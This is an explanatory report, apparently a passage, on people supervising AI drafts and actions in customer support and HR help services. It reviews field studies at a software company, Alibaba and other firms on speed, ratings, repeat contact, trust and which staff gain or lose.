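# Human-in-the-loop supervision of AI in customer support and HR help services: evidence on effort, quality and trust

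## Where do people stand in an AI support service, and how is their effect measured?

Large companies repeatedly answer the same questions, such as where a parcel is, why a payslip is short, or whether a leave request can be cancelled. Customers ask a support desk, and employees ask a help service in the human resources (HR) department. Many companies now use language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, to answer some of these questions. Because the models make mistakes, companies still have people use their judgement to help produce, approve or correct the answers. Such a person is usually called a "human in the loop".

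"Human in the loop" is a broad term that covers both an HR specialist who wrote an article two years ago and a clerk who reads every reply before it goes out. These two people cost different amounts and catch different mistakes, so evidence about one is weak evidence about the other. In this report, a support agent is a human employee who answers customers or other employees, and the AI assistant is the software that drafts, suggests or sends answers.

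### One question on its way through the service

In an invented case, Ines works in the Vienna office of a company that also has staff in Germany. She types into the HR chat: "We are adopting a two-year-old in March. How much leave do I get, and is it paid?"

The first person to affect her answer did so long before she asked. Someone in HR wrote the article on adoption leave, and someone checked it. At the software company SAP, as Afzal, Kowsik and colleagues (2024) describe in *Towards Optimizing and Evaluating a Retrieval Augmented QA Chatbot using LLMs*, HR experts wrote model questions and answers from company policy, tied each to its source article, and corrected the logs of earlier versions of the chatbot. The collection came to roughly 50,000 articles, many of them near-copies that differed only in the region or the type of employee. (The "human-in-the-loop" of that project is this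 expert work during development. It does not mean that a person read each reply.)

The AI assistant now finds an article and writes a reply. Under draft review, the reply goes to a support agent, who sends, edits or discards it. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes this arrangement at the Chinese retailer Alibaba. The draft appears in a box that only the support agent sees, and the agent can send it unchanged with one click, copy and revise it, or ignore it and type a reply. Airbnb asked more of its support agents in a pilot reported in *Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). They marked the better of two drafts, scored whether the source documents were relevant and flagged missing knowledge.

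Suppose Ines then writes, "Fine, please book it." Booking leave changes a record, and a wrong booking may reach payroll before anyone notices, whereas a second message can correct a wrong sentence. Some services therefore put a person at the action. In the system that Borovkov, Rykov and colleagues (2026) present in *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows*, the software clicks through harmless steps by itself, and in its supervised stage a support agent must approve the critical ones, such as sending a message or closing the case. (Under selective automation, the stage that follows, the software also takes critical steps alone when its estimated reliability is above a threshold.)

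If the child is instead her partner's, and no article covers that, the case should go to a person, which is called escalation. *Evidence-in-the-Loop* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a customer-service system that can, at each turn, answer from an approved entry, ask for clarification, or hand the conversation to a person. Ordinary program code, outside the language model, limits how often the system may ask and sets the rules for handing over. Because people receive the cases that the software could not settle, a raw comparison of their speed or ratings with the software's mostly reflects how hard the cases were.

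The last position is that of the auditor, who checks a sample of finished cases some time after the conversations close. Wu and colleagues' company reviewed samples of live sessions after launch, and it uses the failures it finds to correct articles, change rules or create new training examples. An audit comes too late to help Ines unless someone writes back to her, but it helps people who ask later, and the company learns from it how often the service is wrong.

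### How the draft comes about, and why it can be wrong

A language model is a program fitted to a very large body of text so that it can assign a probability to each possible next word, or piece of a word, in a passage. It writes by picking one, adding it to the passage, and repeating. Its training text will have included plenty of public writing about adoption leave, but not what Ines's employer grants in Vienna.

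Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is the standard remedy. The service looks up company documents first and gives them to the model along with the question. Leung, Belbahri and colleagues (2025), in *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, set out the usual steps:

1. Software cuts the documents into short passages.
2. An embedding model turns each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meaning lie close together.
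3. The question goes through the same conversion, and the system fetches the passages nearest to it.
4. Another model reads each fetched passage beside the question and puts the most relevant at the top.
5. The language model receives the question and the top passages, and writes the answer.

Afzal and colleagues added a filter on country, region and employment status, which would give Ines the Austrian article instead of the German version.

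A hallucination is a fluent statement by a language model that its sources do not support. Hallucinations result partly from how developers train and grade the models. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) consider facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, which a model cannot infer from other examples as it can spelling. They derive a minimum error rate for such facts after the first stage of training, which should be at least the share of them that occur exactly once in the training text. If 20% of the birthdays occur exactly once, at least 20% of the model's answers about birthdays should be false.

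Later training could teach the model to write "I don't know", but most tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points on average, more than admitting ignorance does. Developers who tune their models to do well on such tests are teaching them to guess. Kalai and colleagues say their analysis also applies to models with search and retrieval, which matters when the retrieved documents lack the answer.

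Retrieval introduces errors of its own, and Leung and colleagues list 16 types across the whole chain. Several could occur in Ines's case. The cut between two passages may fall after the heading "Adoption leave", so that the next passage gives a number of weeks for "this leave" and the search never connects it with her question. The search may fetch the rules for leave after a birth. Or the documents may not cover adopting a partner's child, and the model writes that no leave is available when it should have declined to answer. Conflicting documents can also cause errors, as *SoK* (2026), a survey of retrieval systems, points out. *EvidenT* (2026) describes a failure that is harder for a reviewer to catch, in which models cite the correct document but attach a claim that the document does not contain. A link to the right article therefore doesn't prove that the sentence above it is true.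 *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) adds that nothing in the writing style distinguishes an invented date or figure from a real one.

Many wrong answers are not hallucinations. If the adoption article is out of date and the AI assistant summarises it faithfully, a support agent who checks the draft against the article will pass it. Stopping this error takes someone who keeps the articles current, or a reviewer who happens to know the new rule. Separating the five positions is useful in practice because the person best placed to catch a mistake depends on where it entered.

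### Measures of effort

Handling time usually means the time from when a case opens to when it closes. It is easy to log, but it includes waiting as well as work. A chat may stay open while the customer looks for a receipt or another department approves a refund, and support agents commonly work on other chats in the meantime. Active time is meant to count only the work. In Ni and colleagues' data, the average chat stayed open for about 466 seconds, and the support agent spent about 181 of those in other chats, which leaves roughly 285 seconds of active time. Even that figure can include time the support agent spent waiting.

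Borovkov and colleagues average active time over all customers, counting cases that the software completes alone as zero. This is a sensible measure of total labour, but it can fall while the remaining work gets harder. Say ten cases take 200 seconds each. The software takes over the four easy ones, and the other six now take 250 seconds each. The average drops from 200 to 150 seconds, although every case that still reaches a person takes longer. Neither measure counts the hours spent writing articles or auditing samples, or the time Ines spends rephrasing her question.

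### Measures of quality

Expert ratings are the most direct measure of quality. In the SAP study by Afzal and colleagues, one HR expert scored 100 answers from 1 to 5 on readability, relevance, truthfulness and usability. Borovkov and colleagues had raters score whether each case was resolved correctly on a scale from 0 to 100, without telling them which system had handled it. Experts are expensive, so samples are small, and with only one rater there is no way to tell how far another expert would have agreed. It also matters which scale a study reports, because an answer can score 5 for readability and 1 for truthfulness, and an average of the two hides the fact that the answer is untrue.

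Customer ratings are easier to collect and more plentiful by comparison, but customers rated only about 15% of the chats in Ni and colleagues' data, and those who rate may differ from those who don't. More seriously, most customers cannot check what they have been told. If Ines is wrongly told that she has sixteen weeks on full pay, she may well give the answer five stars and discover the mistake only when she sees her April payslip. Raters in general often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one, according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), so ratings are a particularly poor way to detect hallucinations.

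Repeat contact measures customers' behaviour instead of their opinions. Ni and colleagues count a chat as a failure if the same customer returns with the same issue within three days. This works for a refund that did not arrive, but it misses customers who give up and errors that take longer than three days to surface, which include nearly every error in Ines's case. It can also count a correct answer as a failure when a customer comes back only to ask why an approved refund is slow.

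### Trust and reliance

Trust is a person's stated willingness to depend on the service, and researchers measure it with questionnaires. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of such questionnaires, describes a twelve-item scale and a shorter three-item one, and warns that a high or low score alone cannot establish good judgement. Reliance is what the person does with the service's answer. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) define over-reliance as accepting a wrong answer and under-reliance as rejecting a right one.

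Support desks often measure reliance by the adoption rate, the share of cases in which the support agent uses the draft, edited or not. A rate of 90% could mean that the drafts are excellent or that agents aren't reading them carefully. To tell which, a researcher has to know which drafts were wrong, and experiments on over-reliance are set up to provide that information. Rejections don't reliably indicate bad drafts either, because support agents also turn down sound suggestions that they would have worded differently.

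### Three comparisons that get confused

Suppose support agents answer 70 of 100 leave questions correctly when working alone and 85 when they have AI drafts. The improvement of 15 measures the effect of giving staff AI. Measuring the effect of the human check also requires knowing how many of the 100 drafts would have been right if nobody had read them. The same improvement could occur with 60 correct drafts, in which case the agents add 25 correct answers, or with 95, in which case they reduce the total by 10.

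Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, give the two questions separate names. Write *H* for the share of cases that people get right alone, *A* for the share that the AI gets right alone, and *F* for the share of final answers that are right. "Human augmentation" means *F* > *H*. "AI augmentation" means *F* > *A*, and "synergy" requires both. Their classification of cases, by who was right before and after, also makes plain what a check consists of:

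*F* − *A* = (share of cases where the AI was wrong and the final answer is right) − (share where the AI was right and the final answer is wrong)

If 95 of 100 AI drafts are good, and support agents fix 2 of the 5 bad ones but spoil 12 of the good ones, 85 good drafts remain (95 + 2 − 12). Checking drafts improves quality only if agents fix more than they spoil, and even then the improvement has to justify the time the checks take.

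Most studies cannot show what human reviewers add because they do not test the AI alone. In *AutoAnalysis*, by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), a continuously updated synthesis of experiments on people working with generative AI, only 171 of 1,955 measured effects come with such a test. Field experiments in support have the same gap, understandably, because companies are reluctant to send real customers AI drafts that no one has read. At Alibaba, one group of support agents had the drafts and the other did not, but no group of customers received the drafts unread, so the experiment could not measure what the agents added to them.

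The remaining comparison is between what users say they trust and what they do. Ines may tell a survey that she distrusts the chatbot and still plan her spring around its answer, because the HR office takes a week to reply. A colleague may give it the highest rating and phone HR anyway. Raees and Papangelis note that people sometimes have to rely on a system they do not trust highly. So if a label reading "checked by our HR team" raises trust scores, that does not show whether anyone acts differently. Whether they should act differently depends on how good the answers are.

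### Being given the tool and using it

Even the comparison of staff with and without AI has two versions, because support agents who have an AI assistant often ignore it. An invented experiment shows the difference. A company has a large number of support agents and gives a random half of them the tool. A quarter of those will use it, and they happen to be the slower ones:

| | Share of group | Seconds per case without the tool | Seconds per case with access |
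| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Would use it | 25% | 560 | 520 |
| Would ignore it | 75% | 480 | 480 |
| Average | | 500 | 490 |

The effect of access, or intention-to-treat effect, is the difference between the two group averages, here 10 seconds saved. It includes everyone who was offered the tool, so the people who ignored it dilute the figure, as J-PAL's *Threats and Analysis*, a teaching guide for field experiments, explains. The effect of use, or local average treatment effect, corrects for this dilution. If the whole saving comes from the quarter who used the tool, they saved an average of 10 ÷ 0.25 = 40 seconds each. Joshua Angrist and Guido Imbens published this method in 1994 for cases where, as Nobel Prize Outreach's *Joshua D. Angrist* puts it, nobody can force or forbid people to take part.

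Comparing users with non-users within the group that has access is misleading. Users take 520 seconds and non-users 480, so the tool appears to add 40 seconds when it saves 40, because the people who chose to use it were slower to begin with. The division avoids this problem because it starts from two groups that random assignment made similar.

It does rest on assumptions. Chance has to decide who gets access, and the offer must not put anyone off using the tool. Access must also change nothing for those who never use it, which would fail if a box of unwanted suggestions distracted them. Ni and colleagues tested for that by looking separately at support agents who had the AI assistant and never touched it. (They measure use as a share of each day's chats, so their effect of use compares using it in every chat with using it in none.)

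The 40-second saving also applies only to people who used the tool because they were offered it. The other three quarters might save less time, or lose time, if the company made them use it too. The 10-second figure is the relevant one for a manager deciding whether to turn on the AI assistant and let staff choose whether to use it.

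## Do AI drafts reviewed by staff make support faster and better?

A company can test draft review fairly easily by turning on AI drafts for some support agents and using records it already keeps to compare them with the other agents. Researchers have done this in three large field studies, at a software company, at Alibaba and at a company that sells subscriptions. All three compare staff who have AI with staff who work without it, so they show how AI affects the staff's work but not how much the staff improve on what the AI would do alone.

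### A software company: 15% more problems solved per hour

In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023; figures from the November 2024 version) followed 5,172 support agents who answered technical questions for a large software company. Most worked in the Philippines, and their customers were small businesses in the United States. Chats lasted 40 minutes on average, and agents spent much of that time working out what was wrong.

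The AI assistant monitored each chat and showed the support agent suggested replies and links to the company's technical documents. Its supplier built it on a then-recent version of GPT, OpenAI's family of language models, and trained it further on past customer chats. The training data recorded how each chat ended, how long it took, and whether the support agent was one of the company's top performers. The model could therefore learn which wording tended to go with quick, successful chats. It made no suggestions when it had too few similar cases.

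Most of the rollout happened in the autumn and winter of 2020–21, about two years before ChatGPT appeared. Everyone needed a three-hour training session, only two people taught the sessions, and the company had a limited budget for licences, so staff got the tool gradually. Except in a small randomised pilot, managers picked who went first. Employees of the AI firm told the researchers that managers mainly wanted to avoid taking a whole team off the chats at once. On an average team, 5% of the staff had the tool in October 2020 and about 70% had it in January 2021. The data cover 3 million chats, and 1,636 support agents handled 1.2 million of those with the tool switched on.

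Since managers did the choosing, simple comparisons exaggerate the benefit. Support agents with the tool solved 2.5 problems an hour, and those who never got it solved 1.7, a difference of 47%. But the people who got the tool were already solving 2.0 an hour beforehand, which brings the gain down to 25%. Some of that would have come anyway, because people in this job get better over their first months. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore used difference-in-differences, a method that compares how a support agent's results change when the tool arrives with how other people's results change over the same months. Their equation amounts to this:

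problems solved per hour = the support agent's usual level + the effect of that month + the effect of time in the job + *β* × (1 with the tool, 0 without) + chance variation

The estimate of *β*, which is an effect of access, comes to 15% of the average before the tool.

The method controls for any lasting differences between people. It would still overstate the benefit if managers tended to choose people who were about to improve anyway. The way managers reportedly scheduled the training makes that less likely but doesn't rule it out. A staggered rollout can also distort the estimate if the tool's effect changes over time, because people who already have the tool serve as the comparison for people who get it later. Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated the analysis with four newer methods that deal with this problem and got similar results.

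The company had two measures of quality. One was the share of chats in which the support agent solved the problem. The other was the net promoter score, for which the company asks a random sample of customers whether they would recommend the support agent and subtracts the percentage who would not from the percentage who would. The 15% gain reflects shorter chats, more chats handled at the same time, and a small rise in the share of problems solved. Net promoter scores look much the same with and without the tool in the raw data, although customers wrote more politely and asked for a manager less often. So most of the gain was speed, and quality did not suffer on average, though it slipped a little among the most skilled staff. (Subcontractors did not record quality consistently for all their staff, so the 15% rests on fewer people than the 5,172.)

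### Alibaba: a randomised test with smaller gains

Ni and colleagues studied a randomized experiment at Taobao, Alibaba's main shopping platform, so managers' choices about who got the drafts could not bias the comparison. The experiment covered 5,940 support agents with less than a year in the job. For four weeks from 23 January 2024, a random 2,895 of them had the AI assistant and the other 3,045 did not. They handled refunds, exchanges, shipping fees and similar matters, and customers reached them only after a chatbot had failed to settle the issue. The data cover about 2.56 million chats and include the four weeks before the experiment, so the researchers could measure how each agent changed.

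The AI assistant ran on Alibaba's Qwen language models and was used more narrowly than the one at the software company. It worked only in the opening stage of a chat, where it identified the likely problem and suggested a next step, such as speeding up an exchange. Everyone, including the comparison group, could search a library of standard replies and procedures.

| Outcome | Effect of access | Effect of use (a draft in every chat, against none) |
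| --- | --- | --- |
| Time to identify the problem | 8.2% shorter (3.2 seconds) | 28% shorter |
| Chat duration | 1.1% shorter (5.7 seconds) | 4.2% shorter |
| Dissatisfied customers (rating of 1 or 2) | 1.2 percentage points fewer | 5.4 percentage points fewer |
| Average rating, from 1 to 5 | 0.042 higher | 0.184 higher |
| Repeat contact within three days | no change | no change |

(Ni and colleagues give the effect of use on identification time as 32.3%. They measured time in logarithms, and their coefficient of −0.323 converts to a reduction of 28%.)

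The effects of access are small. A fall of 1.2 percentage points means about one fewer dissatisfied customer in every 80 rated chats. Taobao received about 400,000 requests a day for such chats. If the effect held for all staff, saving 5.7 seconds on each chat would cut open chat time by roughly 630 hours a day. Support agents would save less working time than that, because they usually had two or three chats open at once.

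The study found no detectable change in repeat contact. Overall, 38% of customers came back within three days. The margin of error on the change is about 0.4 percentage points either way, so access to the drafts may have prevented four repeat contacts in every thousand chats, but it is unlikely to have prevented many more.

Access to the AI assistant made much less difference here than at the software company, partly because identifying the problem takes only about 36 seconds of a 466-second chat. Even an assistant that identified every problem instantly could shorten the chat by only about 8%. Support agents spend much of the remaining time contacting the seller or another system to get a solution approved. At the software company, diagnosis filled much of a 40-minute conversation, so there was more time to save. The measures also differ. Problems solved per hour rises when an agent handles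 more chats at the same time, and chat duration does not capture that.

The drafts made chats quicker but did not significantly reduce the time staff spent typing, which Alibaba's system measures as the time the cursor is active in the message box. This averaged 105 seconds per chat. With a draft in every chat, the total time customers spent waiting for replies would fall by about 6%. Support agents also sent more messages for each one they received. Ni and colleagues take this as a sign that staff did not sit back and let the AI do the work, which seems fair. It is less welcome for a manager who hopes to save labour, since staff spent about as long typing as before. Customers had less to do, as they wrote shorter messages and, with a draft in every chat, would upload about one picture fewer in every ten chats.

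All these averages come from support agents who had access to the drafts but used one in only 21.5% of their chats. They sent the draft unedited in 17.1% of chats and edited it first in 4.4%, so review mostly meant deciding whether to send a draft and seldom meant rewriting one. These figures don't measure how well they decided. About 18% of those with access never used the drafts, while 6% used them in every chat. Use grew over the four weeks because staff sent more drafts unedited.

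Support agents' reported use of the drafts differs a little from their recorded use. Alibaba surveyed 834 agents five months after the experiment, and two-thirds said they tended to follow the suggestions at busy times. In the experiment's records, however, a given agent was slightly less likely to use a draft when they had more chats open, by about 0.6 percentage points for each additional chat.

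### Did the drafts themselves raise the ratings?

The table's estimates of the effects of using AI drafts are valid only if having access to the drafts doesn't affect people who never use them. Ni and colleagues tested this assumption and found no statistically significant effect on any outcome among never-users, which they take as support for it.

The speed results support their claim well. Staff who never used the drafts took an estimated 1% longer to identify the problem, with a margin of error of just under 4 percentage points. That rules out a saving anywhere near the 8.2% found in the full group, so the faster diagnosis seems to come from using the drafts.

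The ratings in the same table can also be read differently from how the authors read them. Among staff who had access but never sent a draft, the average rating rose by 0.039, almost as much as the 0.042 for everyone with access. Their share of dissatisfied customers fell by 1.1 percentage points, against 1.2 for everyone, and their chats became 0.8% shorter, against 1.1%. If ratings rose because staff sent the drafts, those who never sent one should show almost no change. Their 0.039 rise is not statistically significant, but its margin of error is about 0.06 either way, so the group is too small to distinguish no effect from one twice as large as the overall effect. The result therefore does not show that access had no effect on these people's ratings.

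The estimated effect of using drafts depends heavily on this. If access by itself raised everyone's rating by 0.039, only 0.003 of the overall 0.042 increase would be due to the drafts. Access raised the share of chats with a draft by 0.228 in the ratings data, so the estimated effect of use would be 0.003 divided by 0.228, or about 0.013, compared with the 0.184 that Ni and colleagues report.

Access to AI drafts could raise ratings even when support agents don't use them, for two reasons, though both are guesses. The researchers count a draft as used only if the agent sends it or copies it into the message box. An agent who reads the draft and then types a reply in their own words counts as a non-user, but may still have benefited from it. Agents may also have tried harder because the company had given them a new tool.

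There are also reasons to be cautious about the 0.039. The never-users chose to ignore the drafts, and nobody can tell who in the comparison group would have done the same. The test therefore compares them with a mixed group, and the never-users' ratings may have been improving faster for some unrelated reason. The two estimates also come from slightly different calculations, one on individual chats and the other on daily averages. Ratings rose most among the staff who used the drafts most, which favours the paper's account, although these staff started with the lowest ratings and had the most room to improve.

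None of this affects the 0.042 effect of access. The 0.184 figure needs more caution, and it would be a mistake to tell support agents that their ratings will rise by that much if they use every draft.

### Quicker replies at a third company

In *Engaging Customers with AI in Online Chats*, Zhang and Narayandas (2026) studied far fewer people, 138 support agents, but followed them for a year. The data cover 256,934 conversations from December 2020 to November 2021. Starting on 18 January 2021, the company switched on suggested replies for some agents at a time until everyone had them, and it told each agent only the day before.

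The researchers treat the order in which agents got the tool as random. They tested whether it depended on time in the job, speed, workload and similar characteristics, and found no significant link, though with 138 people the test could miss a real one. Agents who worked only in chat got the tool about 29 days earlier than those who also worked in other channels, a gap that could still be due to chance. But the researchers also compared each agent's work before and after getting the tool, which removes lasting differences between the groups. They checked that the company had not started to send easier customers to agents with the tool, and a second method suited to staggered rollouts gave effects in the same direction.

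Support agents replied 22% faster with the AI suggestions, according to Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Fast-Talking AI Chat Agent*, a summary of the research. They also sent more messages, and their messages scored higher for empathy, information and proposed solutions when rated using a language model. Customer sentiment, which measures how positive the customer's last message was after allowing for the tone of the first, rose by about 0.45 points on the study's scale.

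Faster replies were not always welcome. Some customers had just come from a chatbot that failed to understand them, and when the support agent then answered very quickly, they suspected they were still talking to a machine. In those conversations a longer delay improved sentiment, which a company would miss if it judged its support agents on response time alone.

Zhang and Narayandas (2025), in *Impact of AI Adoption on the Sentiment of Customer Service Agents*, studied support agents at a meal delivery company. Agents who worked only in chat reported feeling better once they had AI, while those who also worked in other channels reported feeling worse.

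The improvement in customers' tone is consistent with the higher ratings at Alibaba and the politer customers at the software company. But the two main outcomes were response time and sentiment, which don't measure whether the customer's problem was solved.

### Why happier customers still come back

The higher ratings are consistent with the unchanged rate of repeat contact because the two measure different parts of the service. At Alibaba, written procedures set out what a support agent may offer. Ni and colleagues point out that these procedures stayed the same during the experiment and that the AI assistant gave staff no new solutions or extra authority.

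For example, when a customer is waiting for an exchange, a draft helps the support agent see sooner what the customer wants and reply sooner that the seller has been reminded. The customer waits less, explains less and perhaps reads a more helpful message, and rates the chat higher. But the draft doesn't make the seller send the parcel any faster. If the parcel hasn't arrived two days later, the customer contacts support again, as they would have without the draft.

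The experiment did not vary what staff could offer, so this explanation is untested. Evidence from the third company supports it, however, because even customers' mood there depended on whether the support agent had something to offer. When customers wanted to cancel a subscription, the suggestions helped support agents find out why and propose an alternative, and the Harvard Business School AI Institute describes a notable improvement in sentiment. When customers complained about the same thing again, support agents also replied faster, but sentiment barely improved. Those complaints came from faults in the company's operations, such as repeated delivery failures, which no reply could fix.

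Technical support at the software company was different because the customer's problem was often a lack of knowledge. Brynjolfsson and colleagues give the example of a customer who cannot track employees' hours during business trips. If the customer has the premium version of the software, the support agent must find the fault. If the customer has the standard version, the feature isn't included and the customer needs to upgrade. A support agent who gets this right can often settle the matter in the chat, and an AI assistant can help by keeping track of which version the customer mentioned. The share of problems solved rose slightly, while satisfaction scores showed no visible difference, which is roughly the reverse of the pattern at Alibaba.

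So customer ratings and measures of whether the problem was solved are poor substitutes for each other. Before buying a drafting tool, a company could look at a sample of its repeat contacts and ask what would have prevented them. If staff gave a wrong or incomplete answer, better drafts may help. If staff knew the answer but had to wait for someone else to act, the company needs to change who may approve a refund or correct a record. HR services receive both kinds of request. Ines's question about how much leave she gets needs only a correct answer, but a payslip that is €200 short needs someone who can change the payroll.

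### Older models, and systems that now do more than draft

The AI in these studies is old by the standards of 2026. The software company and the subscription company introduced their tools in 2020 and 2021, and Alibaba developed its AI assistant in 2023. Newer language models would probably produce drafts that staff use more often. About half of the 35 high-performing Alibaba support agents who added a comment to the survey complained about accuracy. Better drafts could save more time than these studies found, but Alibaba's figures show that there is little time to save when most of a chat is spent waiting for approval.

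A better model is less likely to change the result on repeat contact, because a more accurate and better-worded draft still doesn't allow the support agent to approve a refund. That would take a change in the rules or a system that can carry out the solution itself, which would also change the agent's job.

Alibaba has already moved in that direction. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) covers a second randomised experiment at the company, run in August 2024 with 647 support agents and 680,676 chats. In one group, the AI handled suitable chats while support agents supervised, and the agents handled the remaining chats on their own. The comparison group handled every chat without AI. The experiment again compared staff with AI to staff alone, but staff now watched conversations and stepped in instead of reviewing drafts. Tuck School of Business' *Even With Humans in the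 Loop, Agentic AI Systems Struggle*, an account of the research for general readers, reports that the system did poorly with frustrated customers who would have preferred a person to solve their problem.

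## Which staff gain, which lose, and how does their work change?

AI drafts help some staff much more than others. At the software company, the weakest fifth of support agents solved 36% more problems per hour with the AI assistant, while the strongest fifth solved no more than before.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues measured skill by ranking each support agent against others with the same employer on speed, share of problems solved and customer satisfaction. They averaged the three ranks over three months and divided the agents into fifths. With the AI assistant, the top fifth handled slightly more chats per hour but solved a slightly smaller share of customers' problems and received slightly lower satisfaction scores.

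Experience made a similar difference. Support agents who got the tool in their first month solved about 0.7 more problems per hour, while those with more than a year in the job showed no gain. The newcomers' figure may be too high, because new staff improve quickly without any help and the published equation for this comparison lists no control for months in the job. The equation behind the 15% average does include one.

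Support agents with the AI assistant improved faster than agents without it who had spent the same time in the job. New agents solve about 1.8 problems an hour. Those who never got the assistant took eight to ten months to reach 2.5, while those who had it from the start reached 2.5 in two months and passed 3 after five months. A third group received it in their fifth month and then improved as fast as those who had always had it. The difference is large, though managers' choices about who got the tool may explain some of it.

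### Drafts that resemble the best colleagues' work

Brynjolfsson and colleagues think weaker staff gain most because the drafts pass on what strong staff already do. The supplier had marked the top performers' chats in the training data. For instance, top performers ask more questions before settling on a diagnosis, which takes longer at first but avoids work on the wrong problem. A newcomer may learn from seeing such a question suggested on screen, while a top performer would have asked it anyway.

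The wording of the chats gives this some support. The researchers used an embedding model to score how similar two sets of messages are, where 1 means the same meaning. Chats by the weakest and strongest fifths of agents scored 0.55 without the tool and 0.61 with it. The rise is fairly large, given that one agent's own chats from different months score only about 0.67. The weaker agents had changed their writing more. But chats also become more alike when customers ask more similar questions, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues call this evidence suggestive.

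The drafts helped support agents most with problems they had rarely seen, as expected if the drafts supply missing experience. Chats about the problems an agent had met least often became 15% shorter, against 10% for the ones they knew best. Across the company, the reduction was largest (14%) for moderately rare problems. It was smaller for the most common problems, which staff could already handle, and for the rarest, where the model probably had few past chats to learn from. The drafts also improved the staff's English, particularly in the Philippines, although nearly everyone already wrote it well.

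### Do staff learn from the drafts or lean on them?

A support agent who solves more problems with AI-drafted suggestions may have learned the job faster or may just be copying them. The software company's data can help distinguish the two, because the supplier's system occasionally failed and left staff without suggestions for a few minutes to a few hours.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared chats during these outages with the same people's chats before they had the tool. When an outage came one month after a support agent got access, chats were hardly faster than before. After three months they were clearly faster, even without the tool's help. This improvement appeared among staff who had often followed the suggestions in their first month, but not among those who had mostly ignored them. So people seem to have learned by trying the suggestions and seeing how customers reacted.

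This is decent evidence that skills did not decay over the first few months, though rare outages and noisy estimates weaken it. The researchers could also measure only how long each chat lasted, so they could not tell a support agent who had learned from one who had become quicker but more careless. None of these studies followed staff for years, and Ni and colleagues name long-run learning and loss of skill as questions for future research.

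The most skilled staff came to follow the suggestions more often, at about the same pace as everyone else, even though the quality of their work slipped. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that the drafts may distract them, or that accepting an adequate draft takes less effort than thinking of a better answer. If the best staff stop writing their own answers, the next version of the model will have fewer good examples to learn from. There was no sign of this during the study, as staff who joined later, and so started on a newer version, gained as much in their first month as earlier groups had.

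### Politer customers and fewer departures

The tone of customers' messages improved by 0.18 on a scale from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive) once a support agent had the AI assistant. This is about half a standard deviation, a large change for this kind of measure. Staff with low or lower-middle skill saw the biggest improvement. The share of chats in which a customer asked for a manager fell by 0.9 percentage points from an average of 3.8%, or nearly a quarter. The staff's own tone hardly changed, because their training had already made them very polite.

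Among staff with under six months in the job, the rate of leaving was also about 10 percentage points lower with the tool than the 25% rate without it. This result is less certain than the productivity figures. A person can only leave once, so the researchers could not compare the same people before and after they got the tool. Managers may also have given the limited licences to staff they expected to stay.

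Pay may also have been a factor. Managers estimated that performance bonuses made up 20% to 40% of a support agent's pay, and they thought the tool might have increased those bonuses. They also warned that companies commonly raise bonus targets when too many people hit them. Staff would then be doing more work for the same money.

### At Alibaba, the best-rated staff appear to get worse

Alibaba's first experiment included only newer staff, so the researchers compared people by how customers had rated them. Ni and colleagues took each support agent's average rating over the four weeks before the experiment and split the staff into fifths. These are the effects of access for each group:

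| Fifth, by earlier rating | Average rating before | Share of chats in which they used a draft | Effect on rating (1 to 5) | Effect on dissatisfied customers | Effect on repeat contact |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lowest | 2.18 | 39% | +0.812 | −21.5 points | 0.0 points |
| Second | 2.88 | 25% | +0.185 | −5.1 points | −0.1 points |
| Middle | 3.27 | 22% | +0.076 | −2.1 points | −0.2 points |
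| Fourth | 3.64 | 18% | −0.024 | +0.7 points | −0.3 points |
| Highest | 4.01 | 18% | −0.283 | +7.0 points | +0.9 points |

(The last two columns are in percentage points. None of the effects for the fourth group is statistically significant, and the effect on repeat contact is significant only for the highest.)

All five groups identified problems faster, but whole chats became significantly shorter only in the lowest fifth (by 5.9%) and the middle fifth (by 2.3%).

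Taken at face value, the AI assistant would be helping the weakest staff a great deal and doing real harm to the best, even though the average improvement is only 0.042 points. Seven more dissatisfied customers in every hundred rated chats is a large increase, given that the best-rated staff used the drafts in fewer than one chat in five.

### The authors' explanation: attention moves to other chats

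Ni and colleagues think the drafts disrupted how the best-rated staff handled several chats at once. Drafts appear only at the start of a chat, so they make it easier to begin a new one. A support agent who starts a new chat leaves an earlier customer waiting, and then has to remember where that conversation left off.

To test this, the researchers used message times to work out how long each support agent spent away from one chat while writing in another. They estimate that using drafts in every chat would raise this time by about a quarter for the best-rated fifth of agents. No other group showed an increase. The best-rated agents also took about 9% longer to reply overall, and roughly 15% to 20% longer in the later stages of a chat, after the AI assistant had done its part. Their customers were more likely to come back within ten minutes, possibly because they felt abandoned partway through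 the chat.

These results are consistent with each other, but some are uncertain. The estimate for time away is imprecise and could be due to chance. Ni and colleagues point out that half of the best-rated staff's moves were to chats in the opening stage, where the drafts appear. This can't explain why only the best-rated staff suffered, because the share was about the same in the three middle groups and 60% in the lowest. The researchers describe all of this evidence as suggestive.

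They reject two other explanations. One is that the best-rated staff got harder cases or worse drafts. Alibaba does use past performance to match customers with staff, but refunds made up about 77% of chats in every group. The drafts also identified the same problem as the support agent about equally often in every group, so bad diagnosis is an unlikely cause. The similar share of refunds is weaker evidence that the cases were equally difficult, because "refund" covers both a two-minute formality and a long dispute with a seller.

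The best-rated staff do not seem to have trusted poor drafts too much. They used drafts less than half as often as the lowest-rated fifth, and they were at least as reluctant as others to use one that named the wrong problem. They also did not lose time checking drafts. They took about 6.4 seconds to accept or reject one, compared with 7.7 for the lowest-rated fifth, and their replies were no slower in the opening stage.

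### Would the ratings have moved anyway?

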